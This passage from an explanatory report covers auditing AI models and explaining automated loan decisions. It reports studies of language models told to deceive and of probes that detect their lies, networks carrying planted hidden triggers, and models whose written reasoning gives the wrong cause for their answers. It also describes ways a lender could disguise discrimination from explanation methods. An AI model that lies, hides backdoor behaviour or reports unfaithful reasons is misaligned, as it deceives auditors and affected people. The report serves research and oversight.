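The task with falsified answers gave the opposite result. In this task, the simulated developer described earlier reports the classifier's response to a different input, the most similar one that received the opposite decision with similar confidence. A probe given only the yes-or-no decision did no better than chance. On average, the score behind the decision added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing.

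Suppose an applicant has an income and debt of 3, and the lender reports the decision for someone with a debt of 2. Either application could be approved, so an approval doesn't reveal the substitution. But if the lender also provides activations of 4 and 1, an auditor with the weights can calculate that both should have been 3. The probe didn't have the weights, which helps explain why its average AUROC reached only about 0.69 even with full access. The simulated developer also passed on real activations from the other input without trying to forge them. An auditor with the weights and the original application could rerun the case and wouldn't need a detector.

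The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. The models judged whether statements were true, under instructions either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

Access to the hidden layer closest to the output added an average of 0.13 to the AUROC, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. With that one layer, 100 transcripts were enough for an AUROC of 0.92, while 3,000 transcripts without it reached only 0.90. Full access added 0.21 for Mistral's model but only 0.08 for Google's Gemma.

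These figures may overstate the value of internals, because the probe without access to them received only a compressed count of the fragments in each text, with no information about their order. A language model that read the replies themselves might have detected more. Goyal and colleagues cite earlier work in which probes with access to internals only weakly outperformed lie detectors without it.

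The probes also did badly on other kinds of lies. With all the data and full access, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. The new lies included telling a user with harmful intentions that the model didn't know an answer, and contradicting the model's established description of itself. On a third kind, in which a model under pressure chooses an answer it wouldn't normally give, the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing.

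A likely explanation is that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which leaves traces in the activations even when the probe never receives the instruction. A model that lies without such an instruction would not have those traces. More training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse, which fits this explanation. An auditor who wants to use a lie probe on the lender's assistant therefore needs one that works on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on, as well as scoring highly on one collection of lies.

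### Reading the weights of a medical network

The audits described so far used activations or gradients. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, instead gave a language model a network's weights as text and asked it to find the fault. The networks screen requests for radiotherapy plans to decide which can go straight to automated planning and which must go to a physicist, for instance because the lowest dose requested for the tumour exceeds the highest dose allowed.

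The main audit covered 21 networks with 433 weights and biases each. Twelve had learned to ignore one of the protocol's four rules, because in their training data that rule had applied only when another did too. Three used an outdated threshold for the dose to the spinal cord. Three had a hidden trigger that let certain faulty requests through if the tumour's volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. The last three had none of these faults.

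Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights, with no tools and no way to run the network. It identified the broken rule in all 15 networks with an ignored rule or a shifted threshold, but in only one of the three with a trigger. It worked partly by calculating when each neuron switches on. In the loan network, the same calculation shows that neuron B switches on when debt exceeds half of income. With only the protocol, Opus guessed wrongly, so its diagnoses came from the weights.

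Outside testing found the same faults faster. With up to 150 test requests and no access to the weights, Opus found every ignored rule and shifted threshold it was given, one network of each type, in two to three minutes per audit. Reading the weights took from a few minutes to tens of minutes. Each approach found one of the three triggers, in different networks. Nusrat and Nusrat also wrote the protocol as a program and compared its decisions with those of all 21 networks on about 400,000 requests. The comparison took 0.4 seconds and separated every flawed network from every healthy one. It was possible only because the protocol was exact enough to write as code, and most tasks people give neural networks aren't that exact.

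Opus had the most trouble with healthy networks. This matters because a regulator who has to approve systems needs an auditor that can recognise a sound one. Opus audited five healthy networks, including two from a pilot study, and cleared only two without being forced to answer. It tentatively cleared a third network when its time ran out and reached no verdict on a fourth. In the fifth, it reported a fault that didn't exist and proposed a repair that would have made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Software interruptions disrupted several of these audits, so Opus might have done somewhat better without them.

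Reading the weights was most useful for repairs. Opus repaired all 16 networks whose faults it had found, changing a median of three weights, and 14 of the repairs broke no previously correct decision among about 420,000. Ordinary retraining repaired all 18 faulty networks but changed nearly every weight. A hospital physicist can review a change to three weights and confirm that the rest of the network is unchanged. But several repairs used weights of 100,000 or more, and these repairs failed when the network ran in the less precise 16-bit arithmetic that many systems use for speed. In most of those cases, every request went to automated planning, including the dangerous ones.

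This method probably wouldn't work on a large model. Simply measuring how strongly each network's first layer weighted its inputs was enough to find all 12 ignored rules without a language model, so these faults were easy to see. In earlier work that Nusrat and Nusrat cite, GPT-6 Astra could not tell from the weights which of two copies of a language model with 270 million weights had been trained to agree with its user. Nusrat and Nusrat also point out that someone can build a hidden trigger that no efficient inspection of the weights would reveal, so white-box access doesn't remove the limit that cryptography places on outside tests.

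### Why the answer depends on the task

The value of access to a model's internals depends on whether the outputs contain the evidence. A fairness gap shows up in the outputs, so an auditor looking for one mainly needs more outputs. A falsified answer can look exactly like a true one, so the evidence has to come from activations, a rerun or a record that the developer can't alter. Hidden behaviours appear in the outputs, but only for some inputs. Activations can help an auditor find those inputs, and so can a large and varied set of prompts.

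Bias can also be an intermediate case. A black-box test for bias might change a name or a pronoun in an application, and the result may depend on which words the auditor chooses. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) instead changes the concept in the model's activations. This method often found substantial bias where the black-box test found little. A second black-box test, which altered the inputs differently, supported the white-box result. A better black-box test could therefore have found the bias, but the white-box audit showed that the first test had missed it.

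### Planted behaviours and natural ones

In most of these experiments, the auditors were looking for something that researchers had planted in the model, which can make an audit unrealistically easy. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its activations, while a behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may be more diffuse. Planting something can also make an audit too hard, if the training damages the model in ways that a developer would never accept in a product.

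*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found such damage in the models from *Pando*. A judge could easily tell their written reasoning from the original model's, and they conversed less well. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them to follow the same rules, using pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of what had been lost. The logit lens improved most at recovering the hidden rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of its poor results in *Pando* may therefore be due to the damage to the models, although this evidence is only a correlation.

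*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the results of such audits depend strongly on how researchers trained the hidden behaviour into the model. When Wang and colleagues re-examined 19 of the paper's models, the logit lens again revealed more about the hidden behaviour in models that had kept more of their general knowledge.

They then built their own models with more realistic faults. Each model answers medical questions with one of three biases: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more often in women, choosing aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models, starting with ten answers that showed the bias. It found the racial bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped with the racial bias, but for the age bias, steering towards honesty made the auditor's descriptions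 slightly less accurate. Without access to the models' internals, the auditor's success closely tracked how often a model mentioned the bias in its written reasoning. Testing only one of these biases could have led to misleading conclusions about which tools work.

Karvonen and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. A small example of the difference comes from Nusrat and Nusrat's pilot study, in which all four medical networks had a second fault that nobody had planted. The networks sent about a quarter of the requests whose only problem was a missing anatomical structure straight to automated planning. Opus found the planted fault in all four networks but did not report the unplanted one.

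## Explaining one decision from its inputs and outputs

Auditors looking for hidden bias study how a model behaves over many cases. Someone refused a loan cares about one case and has much less information, usually an application form and a letter. They may want to correct a mistake, challenge the refusal, or find out what would get them a loan next time. Several laws require the lender to explain the decision to them.

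### The right to an explanation in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 permits them in three situations, such as when they are necessary for a contract, and usually lets the person demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 15 gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage that guides interpretation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that scholars therefore disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to information.

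The leading judgment is the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, rated her not creditworthy enough. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

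An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should receive the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the EU took a different approach, holding that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must show people which of their data the system used, however complex the system is. The Court added that it might be enough to tell CK to what extent different data would have changed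 the result.

Anyone who can query the scoring system can work that out, so the judgment does not require the agency to explain any internal component. The words "actually applied" still require the explanation to be true of the system that made the decision. If the real assessment of CK contradicted the score she received, the agency has to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had also objected on trade secret grounds. The Court held that a company raising this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR.

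This is still the law, but Article 22 could change. The European Commission proposed amending it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, found that a compromise text from the member states appeared to drop that amendment. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations on the final text come next (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

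### Article 86 of the AI Act

The lender in the loan example could argue that the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions do not apply, because a loan officer accepts or overrides each recommendation. The Court of Justice weakened this argument in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, which held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

Article 86 of the AI Act avoids most of this dispute by covering any decision a deployer bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit scoring. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 86*, the affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The lender must provide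 these explanations even if another company built the model. Like the GDPR, the article does not mention internal components.

The right under Article 86 applies only when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. According to an analysis by AlgoSoc, the right will probably have limited practical effect for these reasons, as it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR.

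*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations, argues that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment should also determine what Article 86 requires. BEUC wants explanations that help people recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. An account of one decision would not be enough, because a lender can truthfully tell an applicant that a smaller debt would have led to approval without revealing anything about the past loans used to train the model. To meet BEUC's standard, the lender would have to disclose some of its documents but would not have to explain a neuron or a feature.

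According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act applies in general from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the provisions postponed beyond that date. But the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. It is unclear whether an applicant can use Article 86 before then, so for now the GDPR is a safer basis for a request.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive contains a similar right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* treats the GDPR as an important guide to what that explanation should contain, but notes that not everyone agrees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that people in India have no right to an explanation.

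### Specific reasons from American lenders

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal whether a person or a machine made the decision. The legislative history of its 1976 amendments, quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, explains that the requirement exists because applicants learn little from being told they fell short of a lender's standards, but benefit from knowing that the problem was a recent change of job or too much existing debt.

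Regulation B and its official commentary, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, give the details. The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not omit a principal one. It must disclose a reason such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the residence was too short. According to the commentary, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

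These factors are inputs, so a lender can comply without knowing what any neuron does. The commentary does, however, distinguish between stages of the lender's procedure. If an applicant passes the automated score and a loan officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's review. If neither stage determines the decision alone, the reasons must come from both. A log of what passes from one stage to the next would provide the evidence.

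The CFPB used to give more guidance on AI. Its Circular 2022-03, as the law firm Venable (2023) summarises it, said that the duty applied equally to "black-box" models, including those that lenders may not understand well enough to meet their obligations. *Circular 2023-03* (2023) warned that ticking a reason on the regulator's sample form was not enough unless that reason was specific and one of the principal ones. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents (Federal Register, 2025). It wanted to keep guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, and it left open the possibility of restoring some of what it had withdrawn.

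The circulars were not binding, and their withdrawal did not change the regulation or the commentary. A new rule has since amended the regulation, effective 21 July 2026. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, none of which concerns the reasons for a refusal. A lender that uses a neural network must therefore still give specific reasons, though the CFPB said when it withdrew the circulars that it was also limiting its enforcement to areas where the law requires it.

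### Two ways to explain the same refusal

None of these laws prescribes a method for finding the reasons. Two widely used methods require only the ability to run the model on altered inputs.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed the first in 2017, in a paper called *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the result. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives the example of an applicant who would have got the loan by asking for $16,000 less. In symbols:

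- Find the x′ that minimises d(x, x′), subject to f(x′) = approve

Here x is the real application, x′ is an altered one, f is the system's decision, and d measures the size of the change.

The second method divides responsibility for the result among the inputs. It uses Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group of players. Lundberg and Lee adapted them to machine learning in 2017 under the name SHAP. The method starts from a baseline, such as an approved applicant, and replaces the baseline's values with the real applicant's, one input at a time. An input's Shapley value is its average effect over every possible order of replacement:

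- φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

There are n inputs, and S is a set of inputs that have already been replaced. The sum runs over every such set that leaves out input i. v(S) is the model's output at that point, and the fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. (The literature calls the inputs "features", but they have nothing to do with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.)

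Suppose a lender approves a loan only if the applicant's income is at least $40,000 and their debt is at most $10,000. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $15,000. The baseline is an approved applicant with an income of $50,000 and a debt of $5,000. An approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0.

| Order of replacement | After the first step | After the second step | Effect of income | Effect of debt |
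|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | $30,000 and $5,000: refuse | $30,000 and $15,000: refuse | −1 | 0 |
| Debt, then income | $50,000 and $15,000: refuse | $30,000 and $15,000: refuse | 0 | −1 |
| Average | | | −½ | −½ |

The attribution is split equally between income and debt. The counterfactual explanation is that the lender would have approved the application with an income of $40,000 and a debt of $10,000. Neither change alone would have been enough.

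The counterfactual is more useful to this applicant. Someone who reads that debt was half of the problem might reasonably pay off $5,000, apply again and be refused again. The counterfactual shows that paying off the debt would not change the decision unless their income also rose by $10,000. Likewise, if the lender had recorded a debt of $15,000 instead of the correct $8,000, the applicant could see that correcting the error would not be enough to reverse the decision.

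An American notice could comply with the commentary by listing "income" and "debt". The applicant would get about as much information from that list as from the Shapley values, but would not learn how much their income or debt would have to change.

Shapley values are more useful to someone who has to summarise a decision with many inputs, such as a lender checking which ones usually count against applicants. They are also the only way of dividing the result among the inputs that meets a few reasonable conditions, including that the shares add up to the whole difference from the baseline and that an input which never affects the output gets nothing. But an exact calculation can require running the model on every combination of inputs, which is more than a million runs for 20 inputs, so practical versions estimate the values from a sample.

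### Different methods, different reasons

In the case above, both methods at least name the same two inputs. They can also point to different ones. The three-neuron loan network gave a score of −6 to an applicant with an income and a debt of $30,000, and the lender refused. Here are four correct descriptions of that refusal:

| Method | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, against an approved applicant with an income of $60,000 and a debt of $20,000 | −12 | −4 |
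| Shapley values, against an approved applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $10,000 | 0 | −11 |
| Gradients, for each extra $10,000 | +5 | −7 |
| Smallest change in dollars that leads to approval | No change | About $8,600 less |

In the first row, the baseline applicant's score is 10. Replacing the income first lowers the score to 1, and then replacing the debt lowers it to −6. In the other order, replacing the debt lowers the score only to 9, and replacing the income then lowers it to −6. The average effect is therefore −12 for income and −4 for debt, which makes income look like the main reason for the refusal. In the second row, the baseline applicant has the same income as the refused applicant, so debt accounts for the whole drop in score.

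The difference between the first two rows comes entirely from the choice of baseline. American law leaves lenders a similar choice. Under one method that the CFPB accepts, a lender with a points system picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who just passed. Under another, it uses the average of all applicants. Suppose the pass mark is 100:

| | Income | Debt | Length of residence | Total |
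|---|---|---|---|---|
| This applicant | 25 | 40 | 15 | 80 |
| Average of those who just passed | 32 | 45 | 25 | 102 |
| Average of all applicants | 45 | 43 | 22 | 110 |

The applicant's biggest shortfall is 10 points for length of residence when compared with people who just passed, but 20 points for income when compared with all applicants. When a score adds up points, these shortfalls are the Shapley values with their signs reversed, so the regulation already allows two versions of the Shapley method that can rank the reasons differently.

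*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with data scientists and a comparison of popular explanation methods on real data. The methods often gave conflicting explanations, and practitioners had no principled way to choose between them. A lender facing the same choice has an incentive to pick the explanation least likely to provoke a complaint.

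### Two lenders with the same Shapley values

Even with an agreed baseline, Shapley values leave out information that an applicant needs. Suppose a second lender approves anyone with an income of at least $40,000 or a debt of at most $10,000. Like the first, it refuses the applicant with an income of $30,000 and a debt of $15,000.

The calculation again starts from the baseline of $50,000 in income and $5,000 in debt. Replacing only the income still gives an approval because the debt is low enough, and replacing only the debt does too because the income is high enough. The refusal comes only when the second input changes, so the input replaced last is assigned the whole change, and each input's average over the two orders is again −½.

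The two lenders therefore give the applicant identical Shapley values, although the first requires both changes and the second requires only one. The applicant cannot tell from these values which lender they are dealing with.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a much more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and related methods can do no better than random guessing at some common tasks, including predicting how changing an input would affect the output. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model to find out. In the loan case, running the model once with only the income corrected and once with only the debt corrected is enough to tell the two lenders apart.

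### Explanations that look innocent

A lender can also use these methods to hide discrimination. Suppose its model refuses women it would have approved if they were men, and the lender explains each refusal by using an approved woman as the baseline. Because the applicant and the baseline are both women, replacing the baseline's sex with the applicant's changes nothing, so sex gets a Shapley value of exactly zero. Every number in the explanation is correct, but the value for sex would be zero however heavily the model relied on it.

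Counterfactuals have a similar weakness. Lenders have good reason to exclude changes that nobody can make, since advising an applicant to be younger is useless. But if the search never alters sex, it cannot reveal that a man with the same income and debt as a rejected woman would have got the loan, and she would be told to earn more instead.

Other methods of deception require tampering with the model. LIME and SHAP explain a decision by querying the model with many artificial inputs, which mix values from different people and often look unrealistic. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited this by building classifiers that used a discriminatory rule on inputs they identified as real and a harmless rule on those they identified as artificial. In tests on lending and criminal justice data, the explanations largely reflected the harmless rule.

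An applicant who receives such an explanation cannot detect the trick. An authority with access to the model would have a better chance if it compared the model's decisions on real applications with its decisions on copies that differ only in the recorded sex. Most of the copies would still look realistic, so the disguised model would probably apply its discriminatory rule to them. This kind of paired test is used to compare whole groups, but it also works for one person's case.

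### Several smallest changes

Which change is smallest depends on how someone compares a dollar of income with a dollar of debt. In the three-neuron network, the refused applicant could get an approval by cutting their debt by about $8,600 or by earning just over $12,000 more. Counted in dollars, the first change is smaller. But if earning an extra $1.40 is as easy as cutting $1 of debt, the two changes are the same size, and so is every mixture of them, which would give the lender endless equally small counterfactuals to choose from.

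One solution is to offer the applicant several options and let them choose, since they know better than the lender whether they can find a second job or sell a car. Listing more options also makes it harder for the lender to show only the most convenient one. However, following one option may change other inputs to the model. A new job might raise the applicant's income but shorten their time with their employer, which the model may count against them.

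The advice can also stop working if the lender retrains the network. In the earlier example, training on one past default changed the network's output weights from 1 and −3 to 0.6 and −3.1. If the applicant reduced their debt from $30,000 to $21,400 as advised and then applied to the retrained network, their score would be about −1.7 and the lender would refuse again. Because a counterfactual describes the model that made the decision, it works as advice only if the lender promises to honour it for some period.

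*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching a card to the output of an explanation method to help people interpret it. The paper derives mathematical guarantees for two examples, counterfactuals for loan decisions and SHAP values for medical diagnoses, and argues that such cards could help companies meet their duties under the AI Act. A card for the refused applicant could usefully state which inputs the search was allowed to change and how long the lender will honor the result.

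### Judging people without opening their heads

Defenders of these methods can accept most of the examples above and still argue that auditors don't need to look inside the network. Running a model on different inputs revealed every one of the problems. A regulator could fix the baseline in advance and require several counterfactuals, including at least one test that changes sex or ethnic origin. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result in future, and none of these aims requires a description of the mechanism.

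They can also point out that nobody asks human decision-makers to explain how their brains reached a decision. When a loan officer turns someone down, a court may examine the officer's notes, the reasons in the letter and the treatment of similar applicants. In American law, the CFPB's commentary treats officers and scoring systems alike, requiring an officer's reasons to relate to the factors the officer actually reviewed and a scoring system's reasons to relate to the factors it scored. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that people who demand more from algorithms are applying a double standard.

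People's explanations of their own decisions are not very reliable either. In a 2005 experiment, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked them to choose the more attractive face. The experimenters sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Most people did not notice the switch, and many gave reasons for a choice they had never made. A loan officer could likewise sincerely give the wrong reason for refusing an application.

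A network's decision is easier to test than a loan officer's. The lender can run the same application again with only the applicant's name changed, and repeat this a thousand times, whereas a loan officer can't forget an application and decide it afresh. If courts can reach fair verdicts about people without such experiments, they should be able to do at least as well with models, where the experiments are possible.

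This reply is persuasive for a system with a handful of numerical inputs, where an authority can try nearly every change that matters. It also fits the laws described above, which require true reasons but no account of the network's parts. One objection is that a true reason can still be a bad one. An applicant who learns that the age of their car counted against them still doesn't know whether a lender should be allowed to use it. Looking inside the network would not settle that question either, because it concerns what lenders ought to consider. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* argues for "justifiable" rather than explainable AI.

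The comparison with people is weaker when the lender uses a language model that reads whole applications. A lawyer knows a loan officer's likely prejudices and can ask about them, but a model may react to something that would never occur to anyone. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* adapts counterfactuals to the prompts of generative systems, but a few pages of text can be changed in vastly more ways than two numbers can. Because the model draws its words at random, the lender may also have to run each altered version many times to see whether a refusal has become less likely. An applicant who suspects that her surname counted against her can ask for a rerun with a different one, but if the model was reacting to a phrase in her guarantor's letter, she would have no reason to ask for a rerun without that phrase.

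## Explaining one decision from inside the network

Tracing the calculation inside the lender's model might identify the phrase in a guarantor's letter that led to a refusal. A trace would also show which steps produced the refusal, whereas a counterfactual shows only which changes would have prevented it.

The difference exists even in a tiny network. The single neuron that makes the same decisions as the three-neuron loan network has no step that checks whether debt exceeds half of income, and no counterfactual can reveal that the step is missing.

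Nobody can test a language model on every possible change to several pages of text, so knowing the steps it took could also help the lender decide which changes to try.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, traced how GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, completes the sentence "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely". Both are quantitative analysts at the bank Barclays. They applied the logit lens at every layer:

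- Scores for the next word at layer ℓ = (W × h) + b

Here h is the activation at layer ℓ, and W and b are the weights that normally turn the final activation into a score for every possible next word. In layers 0 to 4, "fall" scored higher than "rise". From layer 5 the preference shifted towards "rise", which led most clearly in layers 9 and 10. The early preference for "fall" may mean little, because training fitted W and b to the final layer only.

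When Tatsat and Shater replaced "good earnings" with "recession risk", the later layers increasingly favoured words such as "fall" and "decline", so the opening words do affect the prediction. But the two traces show only when one word overtakes the other, not which components are responsible.

To find those components, the researchers used activation patching on other prompts, such as "A company with high debt and low cash flow is considered financially", which should end in "risky". A few of GPT-2's 144 attention heads, in layers 8 and 10, pushed most strongly towards the right word, and two in layer 9 pushed against it. These results combine several prompts, so they don't explain any single completion.

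Tatsat and Shater's example sentences also raise a doubt about the test. The two sentences differ only in their last word, which is "increase" in one and "decrease" in the other. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so everything before the last word produces the same activations in both. Swapping those activations could not change the prediction. The changed sentence should have altered the cause, for instance by making revenue fall.

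A proper check on the traced prompt would copy one head's output at a time from the "recession risk" run into the "good earnings" run and see whether "fall" overtakes "rise". The paper reports no such test. The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers did include an intervention of this kind, in which suppressing the refusal feature restored most of the correct answers.

### Finding a cause by editing the prompt

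The lender could instead look for the cause by editing the application many times. Karvonen and colleagues automated this approach in August 2026, in the study that found no benefit from tools that read activations. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), investigates odd behaviour that nobody planted:

1. The model under study answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
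2. Claude Opus 4.6 picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30 per cent of the answers to a prompt, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it.
3. An agent edits the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways, collects 30 new answers each time and measures how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A judge model checks how well these experiments support the proposed explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain an animation script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With inputs of 10 and 2 it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually described each step correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9. The agent measured how often the mistake occurred after various edits:

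| Change to the prompt | Answers with the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 26 of 30 (87%) |
| "max" and "min" renamed "a" and "b" | 1 of 30 (3%) |
| Only "min" renamed | About 7% |
| Only "max" renamed | About 17% |
| Both renamed "upper" and "lower" | About 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | About 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the two inputs do | About 73% |
| Model asked to look for bugs | About 43% |

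The first two rows suggest that the names misled the model. The others show that the model made the error at a high rate only when both names were present, that other names suggesting limits had a weaker effect, and that the rest of the script made little difference. These findings did not require examining any activations.

A single phrase can have a similar effect in ordinary prose. One model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt said "I'm hooked on being accepted". It wrote a comedy when the phrase was "I love being accepted". The guarantor's letter could contain a phrase like that, and an agent could find it by the same method. A full investigation cost about $1.90 in Opus fees, plus the cost of running the model under study.

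Karvonen and colleagues consider the measured effects reliable but not the explanations, many of which probably miss a cause or are partly wrong. A lender should be equally careful. If deleting a sentence changes the decision, that sentence mattered, but the lender may still misunderstand why.

### Three tools that read activations

Karvonen and colleagues used these experiments to test whether reading activations helps to explain behaviour. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. The correct answer was yes if the rate had changed by at least 50 percentage points and no if it had changed by at most 15. Opus could also consult one tool up to five times. They repeated the test with two other predictors. These are the AUROCs for 1,294 edits to Gemma's prompts:

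| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini perform much worse. The results were similar for a second model under study. Allowing more consultations didn't help, nor did having another Claude model improve each tool's instructions overnight.

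Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the tools show which concepts are present but seldom what they cause. The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the subject of the edit and the behaviour. But the natural-language descriptions that Opus requested stated the causal link only three times in 479 cases where the edit changed the behaviour. Vaguer hints appeared in 47 per cent of these cases, and in 30 per cent of cases where the edit made no difference. These hints added almost nothing to what Opus could work out from the transcript.

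Without a stated link, a description can suggest the wrong cause. A user asked what goals people set for their channels on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The activation descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus concluded that the default setting was irrelevant, but changing the setting eliminated the behaviour. A lender that relied on such a description could give an applicant a plausible but false reason.

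Sometimes the descriptions did help. Gemma recommended a program called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Nothing in the descriptions distinguished programs that generate text from those that don't, so Opus correctly inferred that reminding Gemma that a chatbot has to reply in natural language would not change the recommendation.

These tools may still be useful for suggesting causes to test, but a model given only a description of the behaviour can often suggest the same causes. Karvonen and colleagues took the four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed why a model behaved oddly, including the English prompts that received Russian replies. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for possible causes. In every case, each model named the published cause within its first three guesses at least 60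 per cent of the time.

The study's main limit is that it excluded tools that change a model's internals, such as activation patching and steering. Karvonen and colleagues left them out because using them is close to running the edited prompt, which would give away the answer. Someone investigating a real refusal has no reason to exclude these tools and can run any experiment on a copy of the model.

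CHIVE also selects behaviour whose cause a clean edit can reveal, and investigators need internal tools least for such cases. They need them more for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether a model recognised a test without mentioning it. All three tools also read activations, but the link between cause and behaviour may be visible only in the weights or in a circuit. Preliminary work by Goel, Kauvar and Turner in the May 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates* gives some support for this. They found that a feature's connections to later parts of the network help to predict whether changing the feature will alter the model's behaviour.

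### The reasoning a model writes down

Many language models write out their reasoning before answering. The lender could read this reasoning, which contains useful evidence. When Karvonen and colleagues repeated their test on a model that reasons in writing, predictions from the transcript alone had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.81 without written reasoning. They think the visible reasoning probably accounts for the difference.

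But a model's reasoning can also give the wrong cause for a decision. When asked to choose two programmes from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 runs, and its reasoning attributed the choice to the show's popularity. The show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 runs.

In other cases, the reasoning omits the cause of the answer. A user asked for an alternative history in which Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator, but 29 of 30 answers described a peace-seeking Wilson. In 27 of the 30 answers, the reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. Replacing his name with an invented one reduced the peace-seeking portrayals to 3 out of 30, so the model's knowledge of the real Wilson had overridden the request.

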